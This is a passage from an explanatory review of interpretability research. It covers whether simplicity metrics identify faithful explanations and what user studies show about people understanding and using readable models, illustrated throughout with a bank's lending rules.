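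They also tried to avoid this drawback by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with translators that convert the internal signals of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The results are preliminary, and the problem of fidelity returns because the sparse model now stands in for another model and may work differently.

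*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights can be explained. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be, far more than in dense models. The paper also counts zeros as trivially interpretable, which is reasonable but affects its totals. If 999 of 1,000 weights are zero, 99.9 percent of the model counts as interpretable even if no nonzero weight has been explained, so the share of nonzero weights explained is more informative.

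### Damaging explanations on purpose

Accuracy tests can show how much accuracy a readable model loses, but not whether a simplicity metric identifies good explanations. To test that, Selbæk and Hammer created pairs of explanations in which they knew which one was worse.

The researchers took explanations of black-box models from four methods: SHAP, LIME and two that plot each feature's average effect. They expressed each method's explanations as one curve per feature, then damaged the curves in two ways.

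- *Noise.* They moved every point on a curve up or down by a random amount. The typical size of the movement was 0.5, 1 or 2 times the curve's own spread (its standard deviation).
- *Shuffling.* They kept all the heights of a curve but assigned them to the wrong values of the feature.

Suppose a curve adds 10 points to an applicant's score for no recent inquiries and 4 for two, but subtracts 2 for four and 12 for six. Its spread is about 8 points, so noise at level 1 typically moves each height by about that much. Shuffling keeps the same numbers but might subtract 12 points for no inquiries and add 10 for six, so anyone who followed the explanation would apply for more credit to improve their score.

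Selbæk and Hammer then scored the intact and the damaged version with six metrics:

- *Reconstruction*, their own metric, adds up the curves and checks how much of the variation in the black box's predictions the total reproduces on new cases.
- *Faithfulness correlation* is Bhatt and colleagues' check on whether the output changes as the explanation implies.
- *Infidelity* makes a similar comparison after small random changes to the inputs.
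- *Max-sensitivity* measures how much an explanation changes when the case changes slightly.
- *Complexity* is the entropy of the importance scores, also from Bhatt and colleagues. Lower is better.
- *Sparseness* measures how unequal the importance scores are, using the Gini index that economists use for incomes. Higher is better.

The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each metric gave the intact explanation the better score, averaged over the 13 datasets. Choosing at random would average 50 percent.

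| Metric | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Reconstruction | 93.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 88.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.1% | 36.4% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.3% | 33.8% | 28.3% | 32.4% |

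Complexity and sparseness, the two simplicity metrics, gave the damaged explanation the better score about two-thirds of the time. Adding more noise hardly changed this. The other metrics mostly detected the damage, although infidelity failed on shuffled curves. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that infidelity mainly responds to the size of the effects, which shuffling preserves.

### Why noise can look like simplicity

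Selbæk and Hammer say this happens because noise tends to inflate whichever feature it favours by chance, which concentrates the importance scores. Suppose an intact explanation gives three features importances of 4, 3 and 3. Their entropy is 1.09, close to the maximum for three features. If noise changes the importances to 10, 1 and 2, the entropy falls to 0.69. The complexity score improves because the explanation now seems to have one main reason instead of three, but that reason stands out only because of random noise.

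Shuffling adds no noise, so its effect needs a different explanation, which the paper doesn't give. Perhaps real features are often extreme together. An applicant with many inquiries may also have high balances and late payments, so several importances are large at once and the entropy is high. Shuffling each curve separately would break this pattern and more often leave one large importance next to several small ones.

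The result depends on the type of damage. If Selbæk and Hammer had damaged explanations by making all the features equally important, entropy would have risen and the complexity metric would have detected every case. The result therefore doesn't show that simple explanations are usually false. Max-sensitivity probably also did well because of the type of damage, since noise makes a curve jagged. Rosenfeld notes that an explanation can also be too stable. Selbæk and Hammer add that their test may favour their own metric, since they damaged curves and the metric is built from curves.

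Another of their results avoids this problem because it uses only intact explanations. For each black box, they ranked the four explanation methods by reconstruction and again by each of the other metrics. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings always agreed, and a correlation of about 0 that they were unrelated. The average correlation with the reconstruction ranking was 0.003 for complexity and 0.012 for sparseness, compared with 0.452 for faithfulness correlation. On this evidence, a bank that chose the simplest of the four explanations of its forest would be no more or less likely to get a faithful one.

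Simplicity can still be useful alongside a fidelity score. Selbæk and Hammer point out that an explanation spread across 40 features could score well on their metric but be useless to a practitioner. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest considering fidelity first and size second. The experiment gives no reason to object to that order, but it can't show whether the bank's customers would understand the shorter explanation better.

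The test also covers only importance scores for black boxes, not rule counts for readable models. If someone changed the cut-offs in the bank's five-rule list at random, the list would still have five rules, so its R penalty would stay the same. But the altered list would be a different model, and its accuracy on new applicants would probably fall, which a bank that measures both accuracy and size would notice. Damaging a separate explanation of the forest would not change the forest's accuracy, so the bank also has to measure the explanation's fidelity.

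## Experiments on whether people understand simpler models better

Researchers have tested whether simpler models are easier to understand by asking people to predict a model's output, check a given output, or say how the output would change if the input changed slightly.

### What slows people down in a rule set

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested which kinds of complexity make a model hard to use. They wrote decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules that people can read in any order. The rules covered the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

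Separate experiments varied three kinds of complexity:

- *Size.* A set had 2, 5 or 10 rules, and each rule's recommendation listed 2 or 5 items.
- *New concepts.* A set used 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions, which Lage and colleagues call cognitive chunks. A bank's version might be "overstretched", meaning that an applicant has card balances above 80 percent of her limits and more than four recent inquiries. Some sets gave each combination a name and defined it separately, while others wrote it out in full inside the rules.
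- *Repetition.* The facts about the alien appeared between 2 and 5 times in the rules.

Participants had to predict a recommendation, check a proposed one, and say whether changing one fact would change whether a recommendation was correct. The table shows the paper's estimates of how many seconds each kind of complexity added to a correct answer.

| Change to the rule set | Medical rules | Food rules |
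|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

A new concept slowed people down about as much as five or six extra rules. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect of size was less certain than the effect of new concepts, and the paper's p-values for it are inconsistent with its text. The text calls the effect statistically significant only for the food rules, but the p-values are much lower for the medical ones.

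None of these kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people took longer instead of making more mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did find that people simulated longer models of housing prices less accurately.

These estimates give some idea of a reasonable λ. Going from five rules to ten would add five or six seconds per case, or roughly an hour and a half over 1,000 cases. At λ = 0.005, Rosenfeld's R subtracts 2.5 percentage points for the same five rules, so a bank using it would accept 25 more wrong decisions per 1,000 to avoid the extra rules. That would be far too many if the extra rules only added reading time. To justify the penalty, a bank would need evidence that longer lists also cause mistakes, and this experiment didn't find any.

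However, the participants were unusually good at this kind of task. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed only 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, an earlier paper by Lage, Chen and colleagues on the food experiments, reports that about 62 percent of participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Longer lists might well cause more mistakes among people who fail the practice questions, as many of a bank's applicants could. The experiment also stopped at ten rules, so it provides little evidence about lists of 50 or 500.

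### Names that make rules shorter and slower to read

Lage and colleagues expected named concepts to help, because replacing two conditions with a term like "overstretched" makes each rule shorter. But participants were 13 seconds slower with named concepts in the medical experiment and 8 seconds slower in the food experiment. The separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, or people may prefer reading one long line to two short ones.

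This result is a problem for metrics that reward short rules, because a constructed feature can lower a rule count, as "odd number true" did, but people then have to look up what its name means. However, the names in this experiment were new to everyone, and Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether the problem persists when a concept is familiar or appears more often. Loan officers, for example, wouldn't need to look up "card utilisation".

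Designers of decision sets had often tried to reduce overlap between rules, which is similar to penalising repetition. Lage and colleagues suggest that designers should pay more attention to length and to how a model introduces new concepts.

### Counting the steps for one case

A model's size may matter less to people than the work needed to apply it to one case. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed the *runtime operation count*, the number of elementary steps a computer takes to produce a model's output for a particular input. They rewrote the prediction code for each type of model in plain Python, ran it on a case, and used a second program to count every arithmetic and true-or-false operation.

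In a decision tree, each test takes three operations. The computer looks up a value, checks whether it has reached an endpoint, and compares the value with the cut-off. In the paper's example, a case that goes through five tests takes 17 operations and one that goes through ten takes 32. Both numbers fit a simple formula:

operations = 3 × tests + 2

If we draw the bank's rule list as a tree, following the decision for the applicant declined under rule 4 takes 14 operations. The twelve-level tree with 4,096 endpoints takes only 38 for any applicant, while a list of 20 rules takes up to 62. So by operation count, an enormous tree can be easier than a short list, at least for someone who only wants to follow one decision.

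Slack and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. They analysed the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly. The models used artificial data with meaningless features named a, b and so on. Participants saw the tree as a flowchart and the other two models as arithmetic worksheets with blanks to fill in. After predicting the output for one case, they predicted it again for a slightly altered case without filling in a new worksheet.

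| Model | First case correct | Altered case correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would get each case right 50 percent of the time and both right 25 percent of the time. With the neural network, participants did no better than chance on the altered case.

This supports the common view that trees and linear models are easier to understand than neural networks, but it shows that a readable model doesn't guarantee understanding. Almost a quarter of the answers about trees were wrong, even though people only had to follow a flowchart. Part of the tree's lead over logistic regression may come from the format, since following arrows is easier than multiplying decimals.

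People took longer as the number of operations rose, whichever model they were using, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. Decision trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number rose. The logistic regressions and neural networks covered narrower ranges of operations, and those ranges did not overlap, so Slack and colleagues could not separate the effect of more operations from the effect of model type.

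In a later version of the paper, Slack and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the count to analyse other types of model without a user study. Their results support using it to estimate how long people will need, but not yet to predict how often people will be right, except when comparing one tree with another.

### Why a larger model can seem clearer

According to Lage and colleagues, a 2011 experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson found that people sometimes consider a larger model easier to understand than a smaller one. Slack and colleagues add that the experiment measured perceived understandability, and that people rated decision trees as more understandable than rules.

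This kind of rating doesn't show that people could use the larger models more accurately. Someone may feel that a longer model makes more sense because it includes the facts they expected to matter, and still be unable to predict its output. The finding does contradict the assumption that shorter models always feel clearer. In Lage and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people rated longer rule sets as harder to use and were slower with them.

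Leaving things out of an explanation can also damage actual understanding. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Kulesza and others in which people needed complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked. The applicant who was given only three feature names similarly lacks a complete explanation.

Lage and colleagues could not tell whether these conflicting results came from differences in models, tasks, subjects or definitions of interpretability. The results may also conflict because the number of parts is the wrong thing to count.

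### Simple for a computer or simple for a person

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues distinguish two kinds of simplicity in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available* (2026). An algorithm is *computationally simple* if running it takes little computation, and *cognitively simple* if a person can grasp its behaviour with little effort. For example, most people could predict whether a large language model will classify a post as political, even though nobody could follow its billions of calculations.

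They propose that people can predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it meets three criteria:

- It is *available*: the concept behind it comes readily to mind when people see what it does.
- It is *compact*: its behaviour forms a single concept for them.
- It is *aligned*: they and the algorithm apply that concept in the same way.

Popowski and colleagues recruited 1,250 people in the United States and gave each of them one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Participants saw a feed with highly ranked posts at the top and low-ranked posts at the bottom, but no description of the algorithm. They practised with feedback, then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

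These six algorithms show how little the criteria have to do with computational simplicity:

| What the algorithm ranks by | How it works | Criterion it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | Reads one number | None |
| Severe toxicity | Deep-learning model | None |
| Writing quality | Ratings by the language model GPT-4o | None |
| First-person pronouns | Counts words such as "I" | Available |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Short formula | Compact |
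| Likes with random noise added | Reads one number and alters it | Aligned |

People predicted the five algorithms that met all three criteria with an average accuracy of 85 percent, compared with 54 percent for the other 20. The lowest accuracy for an algorithm that met all three criteria was 79.6 percent, and the highest for one that failed any of them was 61.6 percent. For example, people predicted GPT-4o's ratings of writing quality far better than they predicted a count of pronouns.

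Meeting one or two of the criteria had no detectable benefit. For example, the formula with likes, retweets and views uses only numbers that appear on every post, and it has no errors or ambiguity. But it doesn't match any idea people already have, and people did little better than chance with it.

### "Compact" means one familiar concept

An algorithm can be compact in this sense and still need a huge amount of code. For example, GPT-4o is one of the largest models in the experiment, but "well written" is a single idea. A metric that counted features would score the formula well because it has only three, but could not sensibly count the features of a language model reading a post.

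Whether an algorithm is compact also depends on who is using it. Popowski and colleagues give the example of a physician who sees a cluster of symptoms as one disorder, while a patient sees separate symptoms. Similarly, a loan officer might treat missed payments, late payments and defaults as one concept, while an applicant thinks of them as three. Popowski and colleagues could not identify a maximum number of features for a compact algorithm, because people learn to treat common combinations as units.

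This may also explain why new concepts slowed down the participants in Lage and colleagues' experiment. A combination with an unfamiliar name is one item on the page, but the reader still has to remember all its parts. Once people know the concept well, they might remember it as one item. So the right way to count rules depends on what the reader already knows, as well as on which features the rules can mention.

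### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The feed experiment measured how well people predicted an algorithm's rankings, which they can do without knowing how it works. The likes ranking agreed with rankings by views, replies or retweets on every pair of posts the researchers compared, so anyone who believed that the algorithm used views would have predicted every pair correctly. The ranking by writing quality agreed with a ranking by low toxicity on 85 percent of pairs. Two people predicted the pronoun algorithm's rankings almost perfectly because they noticed that posts 15 to 17 days old tended to rank lower.

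Popowski and colleagues therefore also asked participants to describe the algorithm. Only 133 of the 1,250 gave a description that matched it closely or completely, and 125 of these had an algorithm that met all three criteria. People whose description was completely right predicted 97.5 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 55 percent for those whose description was completely wrong. People usually failed because they hadn't found the right concept, not because they had trouble applying it. Many relied on familiar ideas instead. For example, 44 percent of people whose algorithm ignored likes, views and other signs of engagement thought it used them.

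The test was also easier than real life in one respect, because each pair contained one post the algorithm ranked very high and one it ranked very low. A person who can tell excellent writing from terrible writing may not be able to rank two average posts. Declined applicants are often close to a bank's cut-off, where a general idea such as "careful with money" would be least useful. Popowski and colleagues accept that people who want to detect errors often need to know how an algorithm works internally.

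The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met which criteria. Some of the algorithms that failed are contrived, such as one that ranks posts by the share of odd digits in their engagement figures. All 25 algorithms ranked social media posts, and none was personalised. Further studies could usefully test whether the criteria also predict how well people understand models for lending or hiring, ideally with someone other than the researchers judging which models meet them.

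More importantly for readable models, participants never saw the algorithm. They had to infer it from examples, which is why an unusual concept was an obstacle. If they had known that the algorithm counted first-person pronouns, they could have counted them and predicted the ranking. A bank that publishes its five rules removes this obstacle, since applicants can read that credit inquiries matter instead of guessing. The low scores for simple algorithms therefore show that simplicity doesn't help much when the model is hidden, but they aren't evidence that people struggle with simple models they can read.

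### Rules, weights or both

When people can see an explanation, the best form depends on the task. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared three ways of explaining small neural networks that classified wines as high or low quality and mushrooms as edible or poisonous. One group saw rules in the form of a small decision tree, another saw the weights of a linear model, and a hybrid group saw one or the other at random in each trial.

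The experiment had 340 participants and 27,600 trials. People first predicted the network's output, sometimes with the explanation on the screen and sometimes from memory. They then tried to reverse the network's output by changing one feature. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each direct comparison the paper reports between rules and weights.

| Task | Data | Rules | Weights |
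|---|---|---|---|
| Predict with the explanation visible | Mushrooms | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict from memory | Wine | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Reverse the output | Wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |
| Reverse the output | Mushrooms | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Rules worked well while people could see the tree. When it was removed, accuracy fell from 78.7 to 63.9 percent for mushrooms and from 74.8 to 63.9 percent for wine. Accuracy did not fall significantly in the weights or hybrid groups when their explanations were removed. To use a tree from memory, people have to remember the features, the cut-offs and the order of the tests, while with weights they need only a rough idea of which features push the answer up or down.

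This suggests giving different users different explanations. A loan officer who can consult the rules while working could do well with a tree. An applicant who reads a letter once and then spends six months trying to improve her credit might remember weights better, although the experiment lasted less than an hour and didn't test this.

The results also depended on the data. Bin Rawshan and colleagues think rules did better on the mushroom data partly because its relationships were less linear, so a weighted sum suited them poorly, and partly because the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

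Size had no significant effect. Some participants saw trees with two levels of tests and others saw trees with three, while the weights covered either three or six features. Rosenfeld's F would penalise the six-feature version more (unless the evaluator exempted at least six features), but people did not do detectably worse with it. But the range of sizes was narrow and the researchers required only 20 participants per group, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

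### When the explanation has the wrong cut-off

Participants found it harder to reverse the output than to predict it. Similarly, the hardest question in Lage and colleagues' experiment was the one about a changed fact. This is unfortunate for declined applicants, who usually want to know what they could change.

Low fidelity probably made the task even harder. The rules and weights were surrogates for the neural networks, and the researchers chose cases in which the surrogates matched the network's output 90 percent of the time. If the tree's cut-off for alcohol was 11 percent, someone could raise a wine from 10.8 to 11.1 percent and correctly reverse the tree's answer, but the network might not change its answer until 12 percent. People who saw rules made smaller changes than people who saw weights, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues think those who saw rules were relying on the exact cut-offs.

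An inherently interpretable model would not have this problem. If the bank's own model declines applicants with more than four inquiries, going from five to four always satisfies rule 4. The poor result for rules on the wine data is therefore weak evidence against rule-based models, because it may be due to the tree imitating the network badly near the boundary. A fair test would include a third group that used the tree as the actual classifier.

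Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built CoXAM, a computer simulation of a person using these explanations. They first interviewed 24 students to find out how people reason with rules and weights. The simulated person can forget parts of an explanation, make mistakes and choose a quicker but less accurate method. Across twelve experimental conditions, its accuracy correlated with that of real participants at 0.91 for prediction and 0.72 for reversing the output.

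A simulation like this could become a better automatic metric than a rule count, since it can account for memory, the form of the explanation and the task. But the researchers fitted it to the same participants whose results it reproduced, so these correlations probably overstate how well it would predict new people's results. They recommend using it to improve explanations before a user study, not to replace the study. Like Lage and colleagues, they excluded many people, including 300 who failed the initial comprehension questions.

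### Which counts predict understanding, and for whom

Counts of rules and steps predict reasonably well how long people need to work through a model. They predict much less reliably whether people get the right answer, and the best evidence that they can comes from comparing decision trees by the number of steps. The number of unfamiliar concepts predicted reading time better than the number of rules did, but none of the proposed simplicity metrics counts unfamiliar concepts, and software can't count them without information about what the reader already knows.

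The most useful count may also differ between datasets. Lage, in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, reports a method that tests candidate models on people while searching for one that is both accurate and easy to use. The results tended to favour different measures of simplicity on different datasets. According to Slack and colleagues, these measures included the number of nodes in a tree and the average length of its paths. A bank that runs a study to set λ could therefore compare several counts at once.

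The number of steps is a suitable measure for applicants, who only need to follow one case. For a loan officer who uses the same rules every day, the number of steps and the size of the model may both matter less as the rules become familiar, but these experiments tested people for an hour at most. Size should matter most for a regulator, who has to read the whole model, but the experiments with visible models asked only about individual cases, so they provide no direct evidence on how many rules a regulator could handle.

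## Experiments on whether simpler models improve people's decisions

A loan officer can understand the bank's model and still use it badly. Using it well means following its good advice and rejecting its bad advice, so an experiment on decisions has to measure both.

Overall decision accuracy can hide differences in how often people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Suppose the bank's forest gives good advice on 80 of 100 applications. If loan officers follow 90 percent of the good advice and reject half of the bad advice, they decide 72 + 10 = 82 applications correctly. Suppose the rule list also gives good advice on 80, but officers who use it follow 95 percent of the good advice and reject only 30 percent of the bad. They also decide 76 + 6 = 82 correctly, but they catch only six of the model's mistakes instead of ten.

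### Pricing apartments with a model's help

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. With help from a model, participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, number of bedrooms and distance from the subway.

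The researchers varied two things independently. The model used either two features or all eight, and participants saw either its full formula or only its prediction. The two-feature formula was

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

An apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet has a predicted price of $840,000, which participants saw rounded to $800,000. The eight-feature model was almost equally accurate, and the two models' rounded predictions were identical for nearly all the apartments, so people in different groups received the same advice and only its presentation differed.

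This design separates the effect of a shorter model from the effect of a readable one. However, the hidden model was an ordinary linear formula, so it was a black box only because participants couldn't see it. It also had no post-hoc explanation, so the experiments can't show how a readable model compares with a random forest that has one.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of the four groups and in a fifth group that had no model. After ten practice apartments, people with a model went through three steps for each of twelve new ones:

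1. They guessed what the model would predict.
2. They saw its prediction and rated their confidence in it.
3. They gave their own estimate of the price.

The last two apartments were included because the models priced them badly. Each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the three-bathroom apartment at about $1.5 million, even though it had only 726 square feet. The researchers invented this apartment because their data contained none that both models overpriced equally.

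### Understanding the model without using it better

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but on the ten ordinary apartments they did not follow the model significantly more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model's estimates were more accurate on average than people's own. The researchers chose a sample large enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so a large effect is unlikely, though a small one is possible.

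Seeing the formula did harm on the three-bathroom apartment, where people who could see it stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't. On the two-bathroom apartment, seeing the formula had no significant effect on how far people moved from the prediction, but it made their estimates of the real price less accurate. People with no model did better on this apartment than people with one.

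The other three experiments changed the set-up to find out why:

| Experiment | People recruited | What the researchers changed | Effect of a visible formula on catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Worse on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Divided prices by ten, to match typical American homes | Worse on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | Asked for people's own estimates before showing the model | No significant difference |
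| 4 | 800 | Warned half the people about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The third experiment also measured reliance in a different way:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million, the weight is 0.5. This measure distinguishes people who moved towards the model's prediction from people who already agreed with it. The weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Telling people that the predictions came from a human expert made no significant difference either.

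Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people in the third experiment caught the errors because they had already priced each apartment themselves and noticed the unusual number of bathrooms. People who saw a formula from the start might have overlooked it. The fourth experiment tested this idea with the two-feature model and a message in red about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers also stopped asking people to guess the model's prediction, because accurately guessing an inflated price might have raised their final estimates.

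The results fit the researchers' explanation, information overload, although "distraction" might be a more accurate word for the effect of a formula with three numbers. The warning may have reduced the problem without removing it. For one of the two unusual apartments, the remaining difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.10) but was too large to dismiss.

A loan officer who reads rule 4 might similarly check that six inquiries are more than four and move on, without noticing that all six came from one week of mortgage shopping. The researchers suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking for their judgement before showing them the model's, and hiding the model's internal workings until someone asks to see them. They tested the warning directly but left tests of the complete suggestions to future work.

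### Evidence for both sides

Rosenfeld cites these experiments as an argument against user studies because more detail made people perform worse. But the detail that hurt their performance was the formula of a small, visible model, the kind his metrics favour. If λ is 0.005 and one feature is exempt, F subtracts 0.5 percentage points for the two-feature model and 3.5 for the eight-feature one. These penalties don't measure whether people will notice a third bathroom, which the researchers learned by running a user study.

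Supporters of short models can cite the same experiments. In the first two, people who saw the eight-feature formula were worse at guessing the model's predictions than every other group, including people who saw no formula. They also strayed furthest from the model's advice on ordinary apartments and made the least accurate price estimates. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the pattern appeared in both experiments. A bank that intends to show its officers a formula therefore has some reason to keep it short, though the experiments give little reason to think that showing one will improve decisions.

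Whether a visible formula helps may depend on the user's job. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the model's formula, saw how much a bathroom added to the predicted price, and invented apartments that exploited this weakness. They say this would have been harder with a black box. An auditor who examines a bank's model before the bank uses it is doing work like the researchers', while a loan officer with a queue of applications is closer to the participants.

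In an early trial of the third experiment, people who had seen the two-feature formula also began giving estimates close to the model's before they saw its prediction for a new apartment. They had probably learned the price per bathroom. A trainee could learn from a good model this way, but could also learn the model's mistakes.

The participants were laypeople, and the researchers tested only one kind of formula in one housing market, so data scientists or doctors using rule lists could behave differently. The particular formulas may also have affected the results. People with the two-feature model could see six facts that it ignored, which may have made it look crude. The eight-feature model subtracted money for each additional room, to correct for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and some people may have thought this was an error.

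### The same advice in eight forms

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI on Human-Agent Interaction*, compared a wider range of explanations. Their 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as which season would suit a hiker who likes cool weather and is allergic to pollen. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question. One group got no explanation, and each of the other seven got one of these:

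- a decision tree with three true-or-false checks
- a sentence naming the most relevant fact
- a relevance score for each fact
- a description of what would have to change for another answer to be likelier
- three similar past cases
- a probability for each answer
- the percentage of experts who agreed with the answer

The assistant was wrong on five of the 14 main questions, and its explanations for those five supported the wrong answers. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed, trust, or how often they accepted right or wrong suggestions. With only about 36 people per group, the study could have missed moderate differences.

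More importantly for readable models, the experiment used no model. The researchers wrote every explanation by hand, so they were comparing ways of presenting a reason. The decision tree was a picture that always led to the suggested answer. Participants could judge only whether three checks sounded sensible, whereas an officer who finds a bad cut-off in the bank's rule list has found a fault in the system that makes the decisions.

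The tree may have made bad advice look more reasonable. People who saw it rated their agreement with wrong suggestions higher than people who saw relevance scores or the sentence about the most relevant fact. They did not choose the wrong answers significantly more often, however, and Silva and colleagues treat the difference in agreement cautiously because it comes from a single rating question.

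Participants also completed a 30-question survey on how understandable and usable the explanations were. Survey scores had a correlation of 0.56 with trust in the assistant but only 0.15 with accuracy. If a bank asked its officers which explanation they found clearest, it would therefore learn more about how much they trust the assistant than about how well they decide. Silva and colleagues conclude that explainability improves performance, but a correlation can't establish this. People who found the task questions easy may also have found the explanations easy.

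### Readable models against black boxes

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) trained and compared two readable and two black-box types of model on two public-policy problems. One was to identify Portuguese students at risk of failing, so that their schools could give them extra help. The other was to estimate house values in King County, Washington, so that tax assessors would know which homes to inspect. Some participants given a black-box model also saw SHAP explanations.

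The study tested whether people understand readable models better, as many arguments for such models assume. Participants saw the profile of a student or house and predicted how the model would classify it. In another task, they saw the model's output and named the feature that had contributed most. These tasks measured understanding rather than decisions, since nobody had to choose which students to help.

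Readable models had no statistically significant advantage. People working with black boxes had the best average results on both tasks, for both problems. Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a black box does without understanding how it works. People may also have been able to do the prediction task without knowing much about the model, since someone who knows that failing students often miss lessons could guess many of the classifications.

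When participants had to name the most important feature in a decision tree, they often chose the one at the top, whether or not it was the right answer, despite detailed instructions. If the bank drew its rule list as a tree, the top test would be for payments 90 days late. A loan officer who made this mistake would tell the declined applicant that her late payments had counted most, although she has none. The bank could reduce the risk by highlighting rule 4.

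Bell and colleagues also question the claim that readable models lose no accuracy. Their readable and black-box models performed about equally well by general measures, but the black boxes did better on a measure that reflects limited resources, the share of cases in the model's top 25 percent that really belonged there. This measure would matter to a school with enough tutors for a quarter of its students. A bank applying Rosenfeld's D would therefore need to choose a performance measure that fits its task before it could say how far ahead the black box was.

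### Fraud analysts and peer reviewers

Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe a test with professional fraud analysts that their group ran with Feedzai, a financial start-up. The analysts decided whether to approve or decline real online purchases from the past, and the researchers knew which ones were fraudulent. In the baseline condition, the analysts saw the details of the purchase and the model's score. In the others, they also saw an explanation of the score from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter.

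None of the explanations improved the analysts' decisions. The participants were real users doing their real task, so the result is stronger evidence about post-hoc explanations in practice than an online experiment with apartments or riddles. It counts against the bank's hope that a three-feature summary will help its officers use the forest. It doesn't show that a rule list would help the officers more, because every group worked with a model's score and none had a readable model.

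The second test was based on peer review, where a conference has to match each paper with suitable reviewers. Chen and Talwalkar's group worked with an expert to design a simplified version in which participants matched documents. Some participants saw highlighted passages that had supposedly influenced the model. Most of them found the highlights helpful, but this group made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. In one example, SHAP's highlights did not bring out a phrase about rising river levels, the one detail that distinguished the right match from the others.

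A different kind of highlighting, which marked similar passages in the two documents, did help. People who saw it did better than people who saw explanations and people who saw only scores. It gave them information about the case rather than the model. For the bank, the equivalent might be a note that all six credit inquiries fell in the same week. The bank could add such a note to either the rule list or the forest, and doing so might matter more than which model it uses.

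Because the analysts had to take time from their normal work, Chen and Talwalkar also propose a less demanding check called a simulated user evaluation. The researcher trains a second model on everything a participant would see, including the explanation, and tests how accurately it makes the decision. If the explanation doesn't make the model more accurate, it probably contains little useful information for that task. When the group applied the method to fraud detection, the results agreed with those from the analysts.

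This check has an advantage over counting rules because its score depends on the decision people have to make. But the second model isn't meant to imitate human thinking, and a formula wouldn't necessarily distract it the way one distracted people in the apartment experiments. Chen and Talwalkar recommend using the check to choose which explanations to test on people.

### Judging explanations by what people do

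User studies are most vulnerable to confirmation bias when they measure success by how satisfied participants say they are. Participants in the peer-review task would have rated the highlights favourably.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose to judge explanations mainly by observable behaviour. They write about agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Their paper reports no experiment, but most of their measures would also work for a lending model:

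| What participants do | Version for the bank |
|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | Predict whether the model will approve an applicant |
| Say what would make the agent act differently | Say what would reverse a refusal |
| Complete a task together with the agent | Decide applications with the model's help |
| Answer or finish quickly | Take less time for each application |

They recommend including a group that gets no explanation, to measure how well people do without one. They would still ask participants about their confidence and understanding, partly to check whether those beliefs match performance, because an explanation that makes people confident but wrong may be worse than no explanation.

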